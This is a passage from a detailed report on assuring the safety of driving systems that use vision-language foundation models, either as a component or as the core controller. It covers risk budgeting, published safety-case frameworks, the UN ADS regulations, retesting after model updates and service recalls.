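| Claim about the car | Drives past the officer at most once in 10,000 encounters | The same |
| What the model must do | Report "stop" in time in all but 1 of 1,000 encounters | Stop the car in all but 1 of 10,000 encounters |
| Data and training | Recordings cover the uniforms, gestures, weather and light in the ODD | The same for everything the car does in the ODD, plus records of how the company trained and selected the model |
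| Tests | 3,000 recorded encounters without an error | 30,000 closed-loop encounters without an error, with a sample repeated on a track |
| Limit on mistakes | A planner rule stops the car for a person standing in the junction at least 9 times in 10, and the VLM can't switch it off | A run-time checker with its own perception, if the car has one |
| Monitoring in service | How often the VLM's answer is wrong, late or missing | How often the car brakes late for an officer or drives past one |
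| **Weakest step** | Showing that the rule still works when the VLM is wrong | Showing that the tests represent the whole ODD |

#### The component

In the component case, engineers start from the hazard and divide the permitted risk between the VLM and the planner. If the planner's rule stops the car in 90% of the encounters in which the VLM fails, the VLM may fail once in 1,000:

*1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000*

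Testing the VLM and the rule separately takes far fewer encounters than testing the whole car, which would take about 30,000. By the same calculation as for track tests, a system that fails once in 1,000 times has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row, and one that fails once in 10 times has about a 5% chance of passing 29. The company therefore needs about 3,000 encounters without a VLM error, plus 29 in which engineers give the planner a wrong answer and the rule stops the car every time. Each result has 95% confidence, so the two together have at least 90%.

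The saving depends on the planner's rule stopping the car in 90% of the encounters in which the VLM fails, but the rule and the VLM may fail in the same conditions, such as among flashing lights at night. If the rule stops the car in only 60% of real VLM failures, the car drives past an officer once in 2,500 encounters, four times the permitted rate. Engineers won't discover this if they run all 29 tests in daylight, so they should use scenes that the VLM got wrong.

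This case covers only the green light. If the officer waves the car through a red light, stopping is no longer the right response, so the company needs a separate argument.

#### The core controller

Because there is no separate function to test, the safety case has to rest on how the car behaves, how the company trained the model, what else can stop the car and what happens in service. A checker that detects the officer independently would allow some separate testing again and reduce the number of test encounters needed to about 3,000, though these would still have to be closed-loop.

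Even 30,000 test encounters provide little evidence about situations that the test designers left out. Suppose 1% of real encounters are of a kind missing from the tests, such as an officer on horseback, and the VLA fails in half of them. It would then drive past an officer once in 200 encounters, fifty times the permitted rate, despite a perfect test result. The VLM's tests could have the same gap, but the planner's rule in that car would still prevent most of the mistakes, provided that perception recognises a mounted officer as a person.

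Evidence about training only partly fills the gap. A company may show that its recordings include thousands of police officers directing traffic, but the model may have learned to copy the cars around it, which also stop for the officer. In most recordings, nobody could tell whether the model was responding to the officer or to the other cars. The difference would show when the car was first in the queue, with no car ahead to copy.

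Monitoring in service can find a large error quickly. A fleet that drives a million miles a week has 1,000 of these encounters, so a failure rate of one in 200 would produce about five failures in the first week. Confirming a rate of one in 10,000 takes 30 weeks without a failure. But the company is then collecting part of its evidence on public roads, and it needs a way to detect each failure, since most will not end in a crash.

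### Two published cases

Two papers give examples of safety arguments for core controllers. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers passenger instructions, which the junction example leaves out. It uses SimLingo, a research VLA that drives in the CARLA simulator with a camera and accepts instructions in ordinary language. If a passenger tells SimLingo to reverse while someone is walking behind the car, it should refuse.

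The team listed five functions of SimLingo and nine driving situations, such as crossing an intersection, overtaking and reversing. For each situation, they then worked out what a dangerous instruction could cause and what should happen after a safe one. This produced two reusable argument patterns. One breaks down the claim that the system rejects dangerous instructions into claims about particular situations, and the other does the same for the claim that it accepts safe instructions. The second is needed because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first.

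However, the team gives safe instructions no risk rating because it considers them non-hazardous. Refusing a safe instruction can be hazardous, for example when a passenger who can't breathe asks the car to pull over, so a full safety case would also need to rate the risk of refusal.

The SimLingo safety case covers only driving in the CARLA simulator, where other road users behave randomly. One reason it gives for accepting safe instructions is that the car would otherwise collect too many penalty points, which matter only in the simulator. The method takes its evidence from the system's existing documents and outputs, and has no separate step for seeking evidence against a claim. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and malicious instructions, inconsistent perception and the handling of uncertainty to future work. Real passengers will often give ambiguous instructions, such as "Go round him",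 which may be safe if "he" is a parked delivery driver but dangerous if he is a police officer.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to AV2.0, Wayve's end-to-end driving system. One of the seven authors works at Wayve. Assurance 2.0 adds "defeaters" to the usual claims, arguments and evidence. These are stated reasons why a claim might be false, and the developer has to refute each one or accept it as a remaining risk. In the police officer example, a defeater might be "All our recordings come from cities where the police wear dark uniforms."

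The framework has 15 stages: five for requirements, six for testing and four for the period after release. Each stage needs five arguments, one each about people, tools, methods, working environment and "material", which includes documents and data. Each of these needs a further argument about the quality of its evidence, making ten arguments per stage and at least 150 in total. Chen and colleagues publish three samples, covering the requirements documents, the people who do the testing and the methods for monitoring the car after release.

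None of the samples includes a driving result. For example, the claim that suitable people planned the tests rests on the résumés of the test manager, project manager and quality lead, and on reports that check their qualifications. Qualified people can follow a good procedure and still release a model that fails to detect a police officer. The sample tables also have no column for defeaters, a main feature of Assurance 2.0. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their current measures are qualitative and insufficient for complex evidence. Wayve may have driving results that it hasn't published, so the samples aren't evidence that its full case is weak.

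Two choices in the framework cause problems for a core controller. First, it replaces the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe with the claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements, and adds a side claim that those requirements are complete and correct. That side claim is very hard to support for end-to-end models, which companies train partly because nobody can write down everything a good driver does. Second, the framework includes component development in the requirements phase, so training has no branch of its own, even though it largely determines how AV2.0 behaves. The framework does include a method for scoring the training and test data.

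The difficulty goes beyond driving. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that traditional safety cases start from a precise specification, whereas developers discover what a large AI model can do only after training it. Developers also often have no agreed right answer to test against, so they argue that the model is no worse than whatever it replaces. Driving is easier to assess in one way, because a collision is usually a clear failure. But people can reasonably disagree about how slowly to drive past a school, and a company may have to compare its car with a human driver. The new UN rules make that comparison a general requirement.

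### What the UN rules require

The UN vehicle forum, WP.29, voted for the rules on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are two similar texts under different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement based on type approval, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale and other countries recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

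#### Legal status

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Under the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the agreement object within six months of July 30, 2026 (by January 30, 2027). It would enter into force on the day of its adoption, except in countries that object or give notice that they don't intend to apply it from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date about a month after the vote, which doesn't match this timetable.

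The vote alone is enough to establish a GTR. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 agreement is then expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text. A country that decides it can't do so must explain why in writing. GTR No. 26 therefore places no duty on a manufacturer until a country puts it into national law.

#### What a manufacturer has to show

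Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's review of the January draft of the GTR, describes these main duties:

- A safety management system, which is the company's procedures for managing safety from development through to the end of service. It needs regular independent audits, both internal and external.
- A safety case showing that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk within its ODD. The manufacturer has to describe the ODD's roads, weather, lighting and traffic.
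- Results from simulation, test tracks and real roads, with evidence that the simulations are credible. Authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.
- Monitoring in service, with reports to the authorities on events that affect safety.
- A data recorder whose contents others can retrieve in a standard format.

The draft also includes general driving rules, such as that the ADS "shall not cause a collision", but no numerical limits. In a session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that both texts rely more on these duties than on strict pass/fail tests. A manufacturer would therefore have to choose and defend a figure like the one failure in 10,000 encounters in the example above.

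Monitoring depends on good indicators. GlobalAutoRegs summarises research on such indicators that the European Commission presented to the UN group. On a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. The data came from cars driven by people, so the same indicators may work less well for an ADS.

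#### The careful human driver

The regulation requires an ADS to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". A July 2026 revision to the draft guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats this as a general, technology-neutral comparison. Manufacturers have to explain how they define such a driver and apply the comparison, taking account of differences between countries.

A careful driver is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average crash rate includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If such drivers cover 10% of all miles and have half of the injury crashes, the crash rate for everyone else is 56% of the average (50% of the crashes in 90% of the miles). The human benchmark that Waymo uses is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so the careful driver's rate would be about 2.1. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is well below that. A company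 with a rate of 3 would fail this standard even though it beat the average driver.

A crash rate doesn't show how a careful driver would act in a particular scene. Waymo compared its vehicle with a human driver in a single crash when it estimated that an attentive driver would have hit the child in Santa Monica at about 14 mph. It is harder to estimate whether a careful driver would already have been going more slowly near the school, which is close to the question NHTSA is investigating.

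#### What the rules say about AI

The draft GTR did not require any particular technology, and its duties applied to an ADS whether engineers wrote its driving rules or a model learned them. In December 2025 CLEPA and OICA, the trade groups for parts suppliers and carmakers, submitted *ADS* (2025) to clarify the draft's statement on the use of AI. They had argued in *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) that existing UN vehicle rules still worked for machine learning as carmakers then used it.

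UN negotiators have since become less sure about the current rules. An April 2026 draft from the separate UN group on AI, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, notes that those rules may need evaluation because of how AI systems need to be tested and updated. An accompanying catalogue lists 23 risks, including opaque behaviour, too little test coverage and real-world conditions that drift from the training data. For each, it lists standards that might help, such as ISO/PAS 8800. Britain proposed adding organisational risks, including too little independence between a system's developers and those who verify it.

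The group's final version, due in June 2027, will be a reference document and will not change No. 185 by itself. It could still help an authority decide whether a safety case has overlooked something. If a car uses a VLM to read gestures, the authority could ask how the company tested it with unfamiliar uniforms, but with a VLA it would have to ask similar questions about everything the car does.

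### Japan's proposal and the second phase

The negotiators left end-to-end AI to a second phase of work. Japan proposed a way to start in October 2026, again summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The proposal defines an end-to-end system as a single AI model that performs the whole driving task from perception to decision. Japan sees benefits in such systems, including flexible responses to traffic and less need for detailed maps. It is concerned that people can't easily see how the model decides, reproduce what it did or find the cause of an accident. It suggests first identifying the issues, then discussing them and any requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and finally amending the rules where needed.

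Japan's definition doesn't match the division between component and core controller. It would cover KE:SAI's small driving model but might leave out a VLA that plans the path in a car with separately trained perception. Waymo could also argue that its three-part model falls outside the definition.

Any special requirement would also have to fit the group's proposed mandate, which calls for new rules to be performance-based and technology-neutral. The group would also have to agree to it by consensus. One solution would be a requirement that applies to every ADS but mainly affects core controllers. For instance, a manufacturer might have to reproduce any decision that led to a crash. Alpamayo's trajectory generator starts from random numbers, so running it twice on the same images can give two different paths. A car using it would have to record those numbers along with the images. A planner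 built from fixed rules could meet the requirement more easily. Engineers could then change one part of the reproduced scene at a time and see what altered the path, although reproducing a decision wouldn't by itself explain it.

The second phase officially starts in The Hague on December 7, 2026. The five-day agenda, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes end-to-end systems and ways to assess the careful-driver standard. The group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029. Unless the group moves faster, authorities will probably assess the first core controllers under No. 185 without any rules written for such controllers.

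The existing text of No. 185 also needs work. In September 2026 Britain listed places where it sets a requirement without saying how to assess it, or gives assessment instructions that match no requirement. A guidance document should help, but it is planned for adoption in March 2027, and No. 185 could enter into force before then. A separate workshop, which first met in October, lets authorities compare how they apply the rules.

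The Netherlands has suggested another approach, an "AI management system" that would regulate how a company handles data and develops, tests and monitors its models. It would avoid the need for special tests for each AI product and, according to the proposal, new approvals for model updates. This would help find careless companies. But like the published samples from the Wayve case, a good process is only indirect evidence that a particular model drives well.

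### China, the EU and the United States

China has its own mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026. According to UNECE's record of the January 2026 session, China's representative said that the corresponding national regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions. More detail can make approval more predictable, but if it takes the form of fixed tests, a company could train a core controller on very similar scenes. An authority can reduce that risk by varying the tests without notice.

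The EU already had rules for approving automated driving systems before the UN vote. Their recitals, published on EUR-Lex, describe a safety management system, traffic scenarios for manufacturers and authorities to use, criteria for judging the safety concept and virtual tests, and reports on vehicles in use. The main parts are therefore similar to those of No. 185, though the EU puts more emphasis on agreed scenarios. The EU began with approvals for small production runs. 2024 slides from DG GROW, the European Commission department responsible for vehicle approval, set out a plan to gather evidence from these approvals and then remove the limit on production size, starting with automated parking.

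In the United States, no federal authority approves the driving system before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which by law must be specific and objective. It is much easier to write such a standard for braking distance than for responding correctly to a police officer. States can add their own conditions, as California does when it approves a robotaxi's ODD. The federal regulator, NHTSA, mostly acts after release, through investigations and recalls. It has ordered companies to report certain crashes and calls those reports a primary source of information about possible defects.

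US officials supported the GTR at the UN, but Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not write it into federal regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a docket on July 31, 2026, and plans to accept comments until July 31, 2027. Proposed chapters cover safety cases, safety management, verification and encounters with emergency responders. None of the proposed chapter titles mentions AI or end-to-end systems. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

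A safety case can also lose much of its value if only the manufacturer judges it. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that a safety case risks becoming "a documentation exercise" without independent evaluation. The risk is greater for a core controller, because an outsider can't check its safety case by testing one function against a specification. Most of the evidence comes from simulators, training records and fleet data that the manufacturer controls, and access to these would help an independent reviewer more than a longer document.

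### Do neutral rules treat the two uses alike?

A company has the same formal duties whether the foundation model is a component or the core controller, but the lack of technical requirements makes it easier for a core controller to gain approval. A rule that every ADS must have a pedestrian detector with a set range would suit a modular car and exclude a VLA with no separate detector. Under No. 185, the VLA's developer can instead use the car's behaviour as evidence that it is safe. That seems reasonable, since a readable list of objects makes pedestrians safer only if engineers use it to prevent mistakes.

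SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal for the UN guidance, would require a root cause analysis when the ADS is involved in a collision during the manufacturer's road tests or tests to confirm the approval. If the ADS helped cause the collision, the manufacturer would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the causes. In a car with a VLM component, engineers might find in the log that the VLM output "proceed" and the planner accepted it, so they would know which two functions to fix. The developer of a VLA core controller can retrain the model and show that it now passes that scene and hundreds of variations. The authority would decide whether this counts as dealing with the cause. A strict authority could delay approval of core controllers for months, while a lenient one could accept a fix that works only in scenes close to the original.

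Differences between authorities matter because countries recognise each other's approvals. At the January session, Britain's representative explained that the regulation's expertise requirements apply only to the authority that grants an approval. A company with a core controller might therefore choose an authority that accepts statistical evidence more readily, and could then sell the car in countries whose experts would have asked for more evidence.

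A foundation model used as a component may instead receive too little scrutiny. The safety case covers the whole vehicle, so an authority may never examine a VLM that affects one trip in a hundred. If the manufacturer describes it as "support for scene understanding" and the car performs well in ordinary tests, perhaps nobody outside the company will ask what happens when the VLM wrongly reports that an officer has waved the car through a red light. Approval test drives are unlikely to include that situation by chance.

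The same model can also fall under different rules depending on whether a driver supervises it. The UN regulation on driver control assistance, published on EUR-Lex, includes specifications for physical tests. A company that sells one driving model both as driver assistance and as an ADS would need approval under that regulation for the driver assistance product and under No. 185 for the ADS. An authority should not treat the driver assistance approval as evidence for the ADS, because that approval depended on a driver who could brake.

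Authorities could correct much of this imbalance without writing separate rules for AI. They could ask every applicant which part of the system chooses the trajectory and which learned models can change that choice. For each component, the applicant would then show what the car does when the model's output is wrong, late or missing. For a core controller, the authority could choose scenes the company has not seen, run them in closed-loop simulation and on a track, and compare the failure rate with the rate in the safety case.

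## Model updates

A safety case describes one version of the software, and companies change their driving models often. After an update, measurements of the brakes, sensors and onboard computer still hold if the hardware is the same. Results that depended on the model's decisions, including its entire driving record, come from the old version, so how much they still prove depends on what changed.

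### Four kinds of change

| Change | What still holds | What engineers must retest |
|---|---|---|
| A new component behind a fixed interface | Tests of functions that don't use the component | The component's accuracy and delay, and how the planner handles its particular mistakes |
| A retrained core controller | Tests of the hardware, and of the checker's own perception if it has one | All driving behaviour in closed-loop simulation, with a sample on a track, and the checker's response to the new model's unsafe trajectories |
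| A new base model from an outside supplier | The same as for a retrained core, at most | The same as for a retrained core, plus any simulator or critic built on the new base |
| A change to a model served from the cloud | Tests of what the car does when no answer arrives | The same as for a new component, before any car uses the new version |

A new component can make the car more dangerous even if it is more accurate than the old one. In the police officer example, the VLM failed in 1 of 1,000 encounters and the planner's rule caught 90% of those failures, for an overall rate of 1 in 10,000. Suppose a new VLM fails half as often, but always among flashing lights at night, where the rule stops the car only 60% of the time. The rate becomes

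*1/2,000 × 4/10 = 1/5,000*

which is twice as high as before. Engineers would miss this if they tested only the VLM. They also have to repeat the tests of the planner's rule, using scenes that the new VLM gets wrong. If the component passes embeddings to the planner, even a fixed format offers little protection, because the planner learned what the old model's numbers meant and the new model may use them differently.

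After retraining a core controller, engineers can't test only the behaviour they meant to change. Even if they added only examples of construction zones, the retraining may also change how the car passes cyclists, because the same parameters determine both. The company therefore has to repeat the tests for all its claims, and testing the claim about the police officer alone took 30,000 closed-loop encounters.

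When the base model comes from a supplier, the carmaker may not know what changed in an update. Alpamayo 1.5, for example, drove much better in simulation than Alpamayo 1, although the two models have the same size and the same listed hours of video. The new base model's pretraining data may also include public test scenes, which would inflate its scores. If the carmaker builds its simulator and critic on the same base model, it should update them separately from the driver. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a better grade comes from better driving or a more lenient critic.

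According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain has proposed adding poor management of AI suppliers and of model changes to the UN AI group's list of risks. Another British paper, also summarised there, considers letting authorities approve a supplier's driving system separately from the vehicle. Carmakers could then avoid repeating the same assessment for each vehicle type, but the paper warns that information might be withheld.

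A model served from the cloud can change without the carmaker doing anything. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite numbers fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. The share of generated programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. These aren't driving tasks, but a planner that accepts only the word "stop" might fail to read an answer with extra marks around it.

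If the supplier changes the model, every car would get the change at the same moment. The carmaker therefore needs a contract that lets it stay on a fixed version until it has tested the next one, and it should send the model the same set of questions every day to detect unannounced changes. Without such a contract, the carmaker should use the model only for jobs in which a wrong answer is harmless, such as choosing music.

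### Why retraining can make other behaviour worse

A neural network uses the same parameters for many situations, so changing them to improve results on the current training examples can worsen older behaviour unless the training also includes examples of it. Researchers call the severe form catastrophic forgetting. GlobalAutoRegs lists it among the risks Canada suggested adding to those identified by the UN group.

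NVIDIA measured such a side effect in a small Alpamayo model. Rewarding only the quality of the model's written reasons lowered their agreement with its trajectories from 0.62 to 0.53. NVIDIA could correct this with an extra reward because it was measuring both quality and agreement, but a side effect that nobody measured would remain in the model when it was installed in the car.

A model's average score can improve even when it gets worse at some kinds of scenes. Suppose the old model fails 100 of 10,000 test scenes and the new one fails 80. The update may have fixed 60 of the old failures and introduced 40 new ones. If all 40 involve cyclists at dusk, the update has made the car more dangerous for cyclists, even though it fails 20% fewer scenes overall.

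### How much the old miles count

By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet that has driven 200 million miles without a certain event has a 95% upper limit of 1.5 events per 100 million miles. Now suppose the company updates the model and counts each old mile as only a tenth of a mile. With a weight *w* on the old miles, the limit is

*upper limit = 3 / (w × old miles + new miles)*

On the day of the update the new model has driven no miles, so the limit is 3 / (0.1 × 200 million), or 15 per 100 million miles. The evidence no longer rules out the new model being ten times as dangerous, but it doesn't show that it is.

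Getting back to 1.5 would take 180 million new miles without an event. Waymo's fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so at that pace it would need about 11 months.

A company that updates its model every month would never get there. Suppose its fleet drives 17 million miles a month, and each update reduces the value of all earlier miles by the same factor. However many years the fleet drives, the miles that count just before each update level off at 17 million / (1 − *w*):

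| Weight at each update | Miles that count | Upper limit per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 million | 16 |
| 0.5 | 34 million | 8.8 |
| 0.9 | 170 million | 1.8 |

#### What could justify a weight

Statisticians use the same kind of weight when they combine a new clinical trial with older ones. If an update to a driving model makes an event at most *k* times as frequent, the upper limit on its rate rises by a factor of at most *k*, which is the same as giving the old miles a weight of 1/*k*. A weight of one-tenth therefore assumes that the new model is at most ten times as likely to cause the event.

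Engineers can test that assumption on failures that are more common than crashes. Suppose the old and new models each fail in 40 of 10,000 difficult simulated scenes. The new model's failure rate is then at most about 1.4 times the old one's, with 95% confidence. That would support a weight of about 0.7 only if failures in these scenes predict the event on the road. The result is weak evidence about situations missing from the tests, so a weight close to zero may be appropriate for a new base model with unknown training data.

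A company can also calculate the lowest weight at which a claim still holds. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 21 crashes with serious injury or death per 100 million miles. If a fleet had driven 200 million miles without such a crash, the claim that it has fewer of them than human drivers would hold at any weight above 0.07. The claim that it causes fewer deaths than human drivers would fail even at full weight, because the limit of 1.5 per 100 million miles is above the human rate of 1.09.

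The team that wants to release an update shouldn't set the weight, especially after seeing the results. The company could instead include a rule in its safety case that sets a weight for each kind of change and lists the tests needed to justify it. An independent assessor or the approval authority could then accept or reject the rule before the first update.

### Testing and releasing an update

A regression suite is a set of tests that every new version has to pass. It should include past incidents, each with many variations, and engineers should compare the old and new versions scene by scene. Developers train the model on the scenes it fails, so a perfect score becomes weaker evidence of safety with each update. They can slow this decline by hiding part of the suite from the people who train the model.

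Engineers can then run the new model silently beside the old one, which continues to drive, and examine the cases where they disagree. For a core controller, they also have to simulate what would have happened next if the new model had been driving. If the models differ in some important way once every 1,000 miles, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week produces 4,000 cases to examine. This comparison won't reveal faults that both versions share. If a car's computer doesn't have room for two large models, engineers can run the new one on recordings.

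In a staged release, the company sends the update to a few cars first. Suppose the new version causes a dangerous manoeuvre once every 100,000 miles in that same fleet:

| Share of the fleet | Expected dangerous manoeuvres in the first week | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | 33% |
| 10% | 4 | 98% |
| 100% | 40 | Nearly 100% |

Releasing an update to 1% of the fleet first limits the harm a fault can cause, but a week without incidents at that stage is little evidence that the update is free of rare faults. Vehicles that receive an update in June may also encounter few school buses until classes resume.

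If the new version drives badly, the company can roll back to the previous one. The old version must still work with the current maps, sensors and tools used by remote staff, and rolling back also brings back any fault that the update fixed.

Before releasing an update, the company should decide what results would make it halt the release. Suppose the safety case allows one failure to yield per million miles, and the company halts the release if it sees three in the first million. A version that just meets the limit would be halted by chance 8% of the time, and one that fails five times as often would be halted 88% of the time. For an event as dangerous as passing a school bus while children are boarding, one occurrence should be enough to restrict the cars near schools. Such a restriction can take effect the same day, as Waymo's did for flooded roads.

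### Three faults found in service

On October 23, 2021, Tesla sent version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving beta software to a limited group of owners, and some cars gave false collision warnings or braked for no reason. Tesla began returning cars to the earlier software within hours, released a corrected version two days later and recalled 11,704 vehicles. In its recall report, Tesla traced the fault to a lost connection between two onboard chips, which made the video-processing networks produce wrong estimates of other vehicles' speed. No later Tesla recall appears to concern the same fault, so the fix seems to have held. The fault was unusually easy to detect because drivers could hear the warnings and feel the brakes.

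Waymo also updated its software quickly after its cars passed stopped school buses. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and Waymo reported finishing the update by mid-November. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after that, so the update does not seem to have solved the problem. Later changes may explain why Waymo reports no citations since March 2026, though schools were closed for part of that time. Retraining the driving model may not have been enough, since the remote worker in Austin also gave a wrong answer.

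Waymo's first fix for freeway construction zones didn't solve the problem either. In June, the company recalled 3,871 robotaxis, nearly its whole US fleet (TechSpot, *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones*, 2026). Its cars had driven into such zones at least 13 times (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). Waymo paused freeway service and changed the software (Miller, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, 2026).

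Waymo had resumed freeway service by November, when California regulators ordered it off the state's freeways over repeated incidents in construction zones. Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) reports that the company then suspended freeway driving in all its markets. *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* (Anderson, 2026) adds that its cars were also having trouble with emergency vehicles. Days later, Waymo issued another recall over cars that had driven into closed freeway lanes (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

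The June pause removed the danger as soon as it took effect, but the problem returned within five months. It may have returned because the software learned to handle only the kinds of closure in the known incidents, while crews can close a lane with cones, signs, barriers or a parked truck. By the same calculation as for track tests, Waymo would need about 300 varied closures in a row without a failure to show a failure rate below 1%. The reports don't identify which part of Waymo's system was at fault, so they aren't evidence about its driving VLM in particular.

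### UN Regulation No. 156

*UN Regulation No. 156*, which took effect in January 2021, covers vehicles that can receive software updates and mainly regulates how manufacturers manage those updates. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, describes it as audit-based, unlike conventional vehicle rules. The manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its update management system. According to EUR-Lex, the EU has made the regulation part of its whole-vehicle approval.

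For each update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether it affects an approved system, whether it adds or changes functions, and whether old test results no longer cover the vehicle. The manufacturer must also confirm that the update passed verification and validation, but the regulation lets the company choose the tests. If a modification affects the vehicle's technical performance or the required documents, the manufacturer must notify the authority, which can then accept that the vehicle still complies or require another test report.

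These rules work better for new features than for retrained models. If an update lets a car change lanes by itself for the first time, the manufacturer has clearly added a function. A retrained core controller may have the same functions as before but perform all of them differently. The question about test results is the most relevant, but it requires a yes-or-no answer, and the evidence may have lost only part of its value.

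Two other provisions leave gaps for AI models:

- After a failed or interrupted update, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. This doesn't cover a model that installs correctly and then drives badly.
- The regulation defines an update as a "package" that upgrades software to a new version. If a supplier changes a model on its own servers, the car may receive no package, so the change could fall outside the definition.

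#### Which changes need a new approval?

UN negotiators haven't settled how to handle updates. GlobalAutoRegs lists "System updates and thresholds" as work for the second phase of the automated driving rules. An action plan for UN Regulation No. 156, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Software Updates Workshops (GRVA-WS-SU) reports to GRVA*, includes working out how updates affect existing approvals and how to number the extensions.

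A software identification number links the software in a car to its approval. Under UN Regulation No. 156, the number has to change only if an update leads to a new or extended approval. If the manufacturer decides that a retrained model stays within the old approval, the number can stay the same. An inspector would then need the manufacturer's more detailed records to tell which model is in the car.

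A pending proposal would amend 13 UN regulations, including those on driver assistance and automated lane-keeping, to add rules on these numbers and on software updates. It would also let a manufacturer seek separate approvals for the software in new cars and in cars already on the road, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026). The carmakers' group OICA doubted the value of adding the numbers to every regulation and warned of circular references to UN Regulation No. 156, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026). Better numbers would help authorities trace a model, but they wouldn't determine how much retraining requires a new approval.

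It is also unclear who should check the company's process. Germany reported a case in which one authority certified a manufacturer's management system and another approved the vehicle, which caused problems with assessment and enforcement. Germany wants the same authority to do both. According to a British comment, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, this would have large consequences for manufacturers that use several authorities.

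### The Dutch proposal

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system that would remove the need to reapprove each model update. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would add to the existing management systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates, and would cover how a company controls changes to its models. The proposal draws on standards including ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/IEC 42001, a general standard for managing AI.

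The main argument for having an authority examine how a company tests its models, instead of approving every update, is that the company could then release small corrections quickly. If the authority took three months to approve each update, cars with a known fault would either stay on the road for those months or have to stop running. Companies might also save up changes for one large release, which would make it harder to find the cause of any new fault.

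The objection is that the proposal relies more on the company's process than on its results. An auditor would find missing tests more easily than tests that don't represent real driving conditions. The objection is strongest for core controllers, because a small change in training can affect all of the car's driving. A good process gives more assurance for a component with a clear specification and a planner that limits the effects of its mistakes.

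Authorities could keep most of the speed of process approval while requiring each update to achieve set test results. The US Food and Drug Administration does something like this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes, how each will be tested and the results each must achieve. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A carmaker's plan could allow retraining on new construction zones if the model passes hidden tests chosen by the authority and performs no worse on any group of older scenes. A new base model would fall outside the plan and need a new assessment.

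### China's rules on over-the-air updates

China's industry ministry introduced a filing system in 2022 that sorts updates by what they affect. A carmaker can release an update after filing it if the update doesn't change regulated characteristics such as safety or energy use. If it does, the carmaker also has to submit evidence that the vehicle still complies. Updates that involve automated driving functions need the ministry's approval.

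In February 2025 the ministry and China's market regulator tightened the rules. Companies must test updates thoroughly and file them before release, and they may not use updates to hide defects. That April, officials told carmakers to update less often and not to use customers to test driver assistance software. A mandatory national standard, GB 44496-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and overlaps with much of No. 156.

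The Chinese system makes it clearer when carmakers need approval, but this depends more on the function than on how much the model has changed. A small correction to an automated driving system may therefore face a stricter procedure than a completely new base model for driver assistance. Officials also have to distinguish a staged release from testing on customers, since in either case the company learns things from the first 1% of updated cars that it did not learn from its own tests.

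## Liability

Liability rules determine who pays when a car injures someone. That depends first on who counts as the driver, and only then on whether a foundation model was a component or the core controller.

### Who counts as the driver

With driver assistance, the person supervising the system is legally the driver. An injured pedestrian normally claims from the driver's insurer. The pedestrian can also claim from the carmaker, but must show that the company was careless or the car was defective.

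With an ADS, nobody in the car is driving, so the law has to designate another operator, and US states do this differently. A 2017 Texas law made the owner of the driving system the operator, while Florida's statute treats the system itself as the operator. Both provisions concern traffic rules and don't determine who pays for injuries. Software can't pay damages, so an injured person in Florida still has to find a company to sue and a legal ground for suing it.

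#### Britain: the insurer pays first

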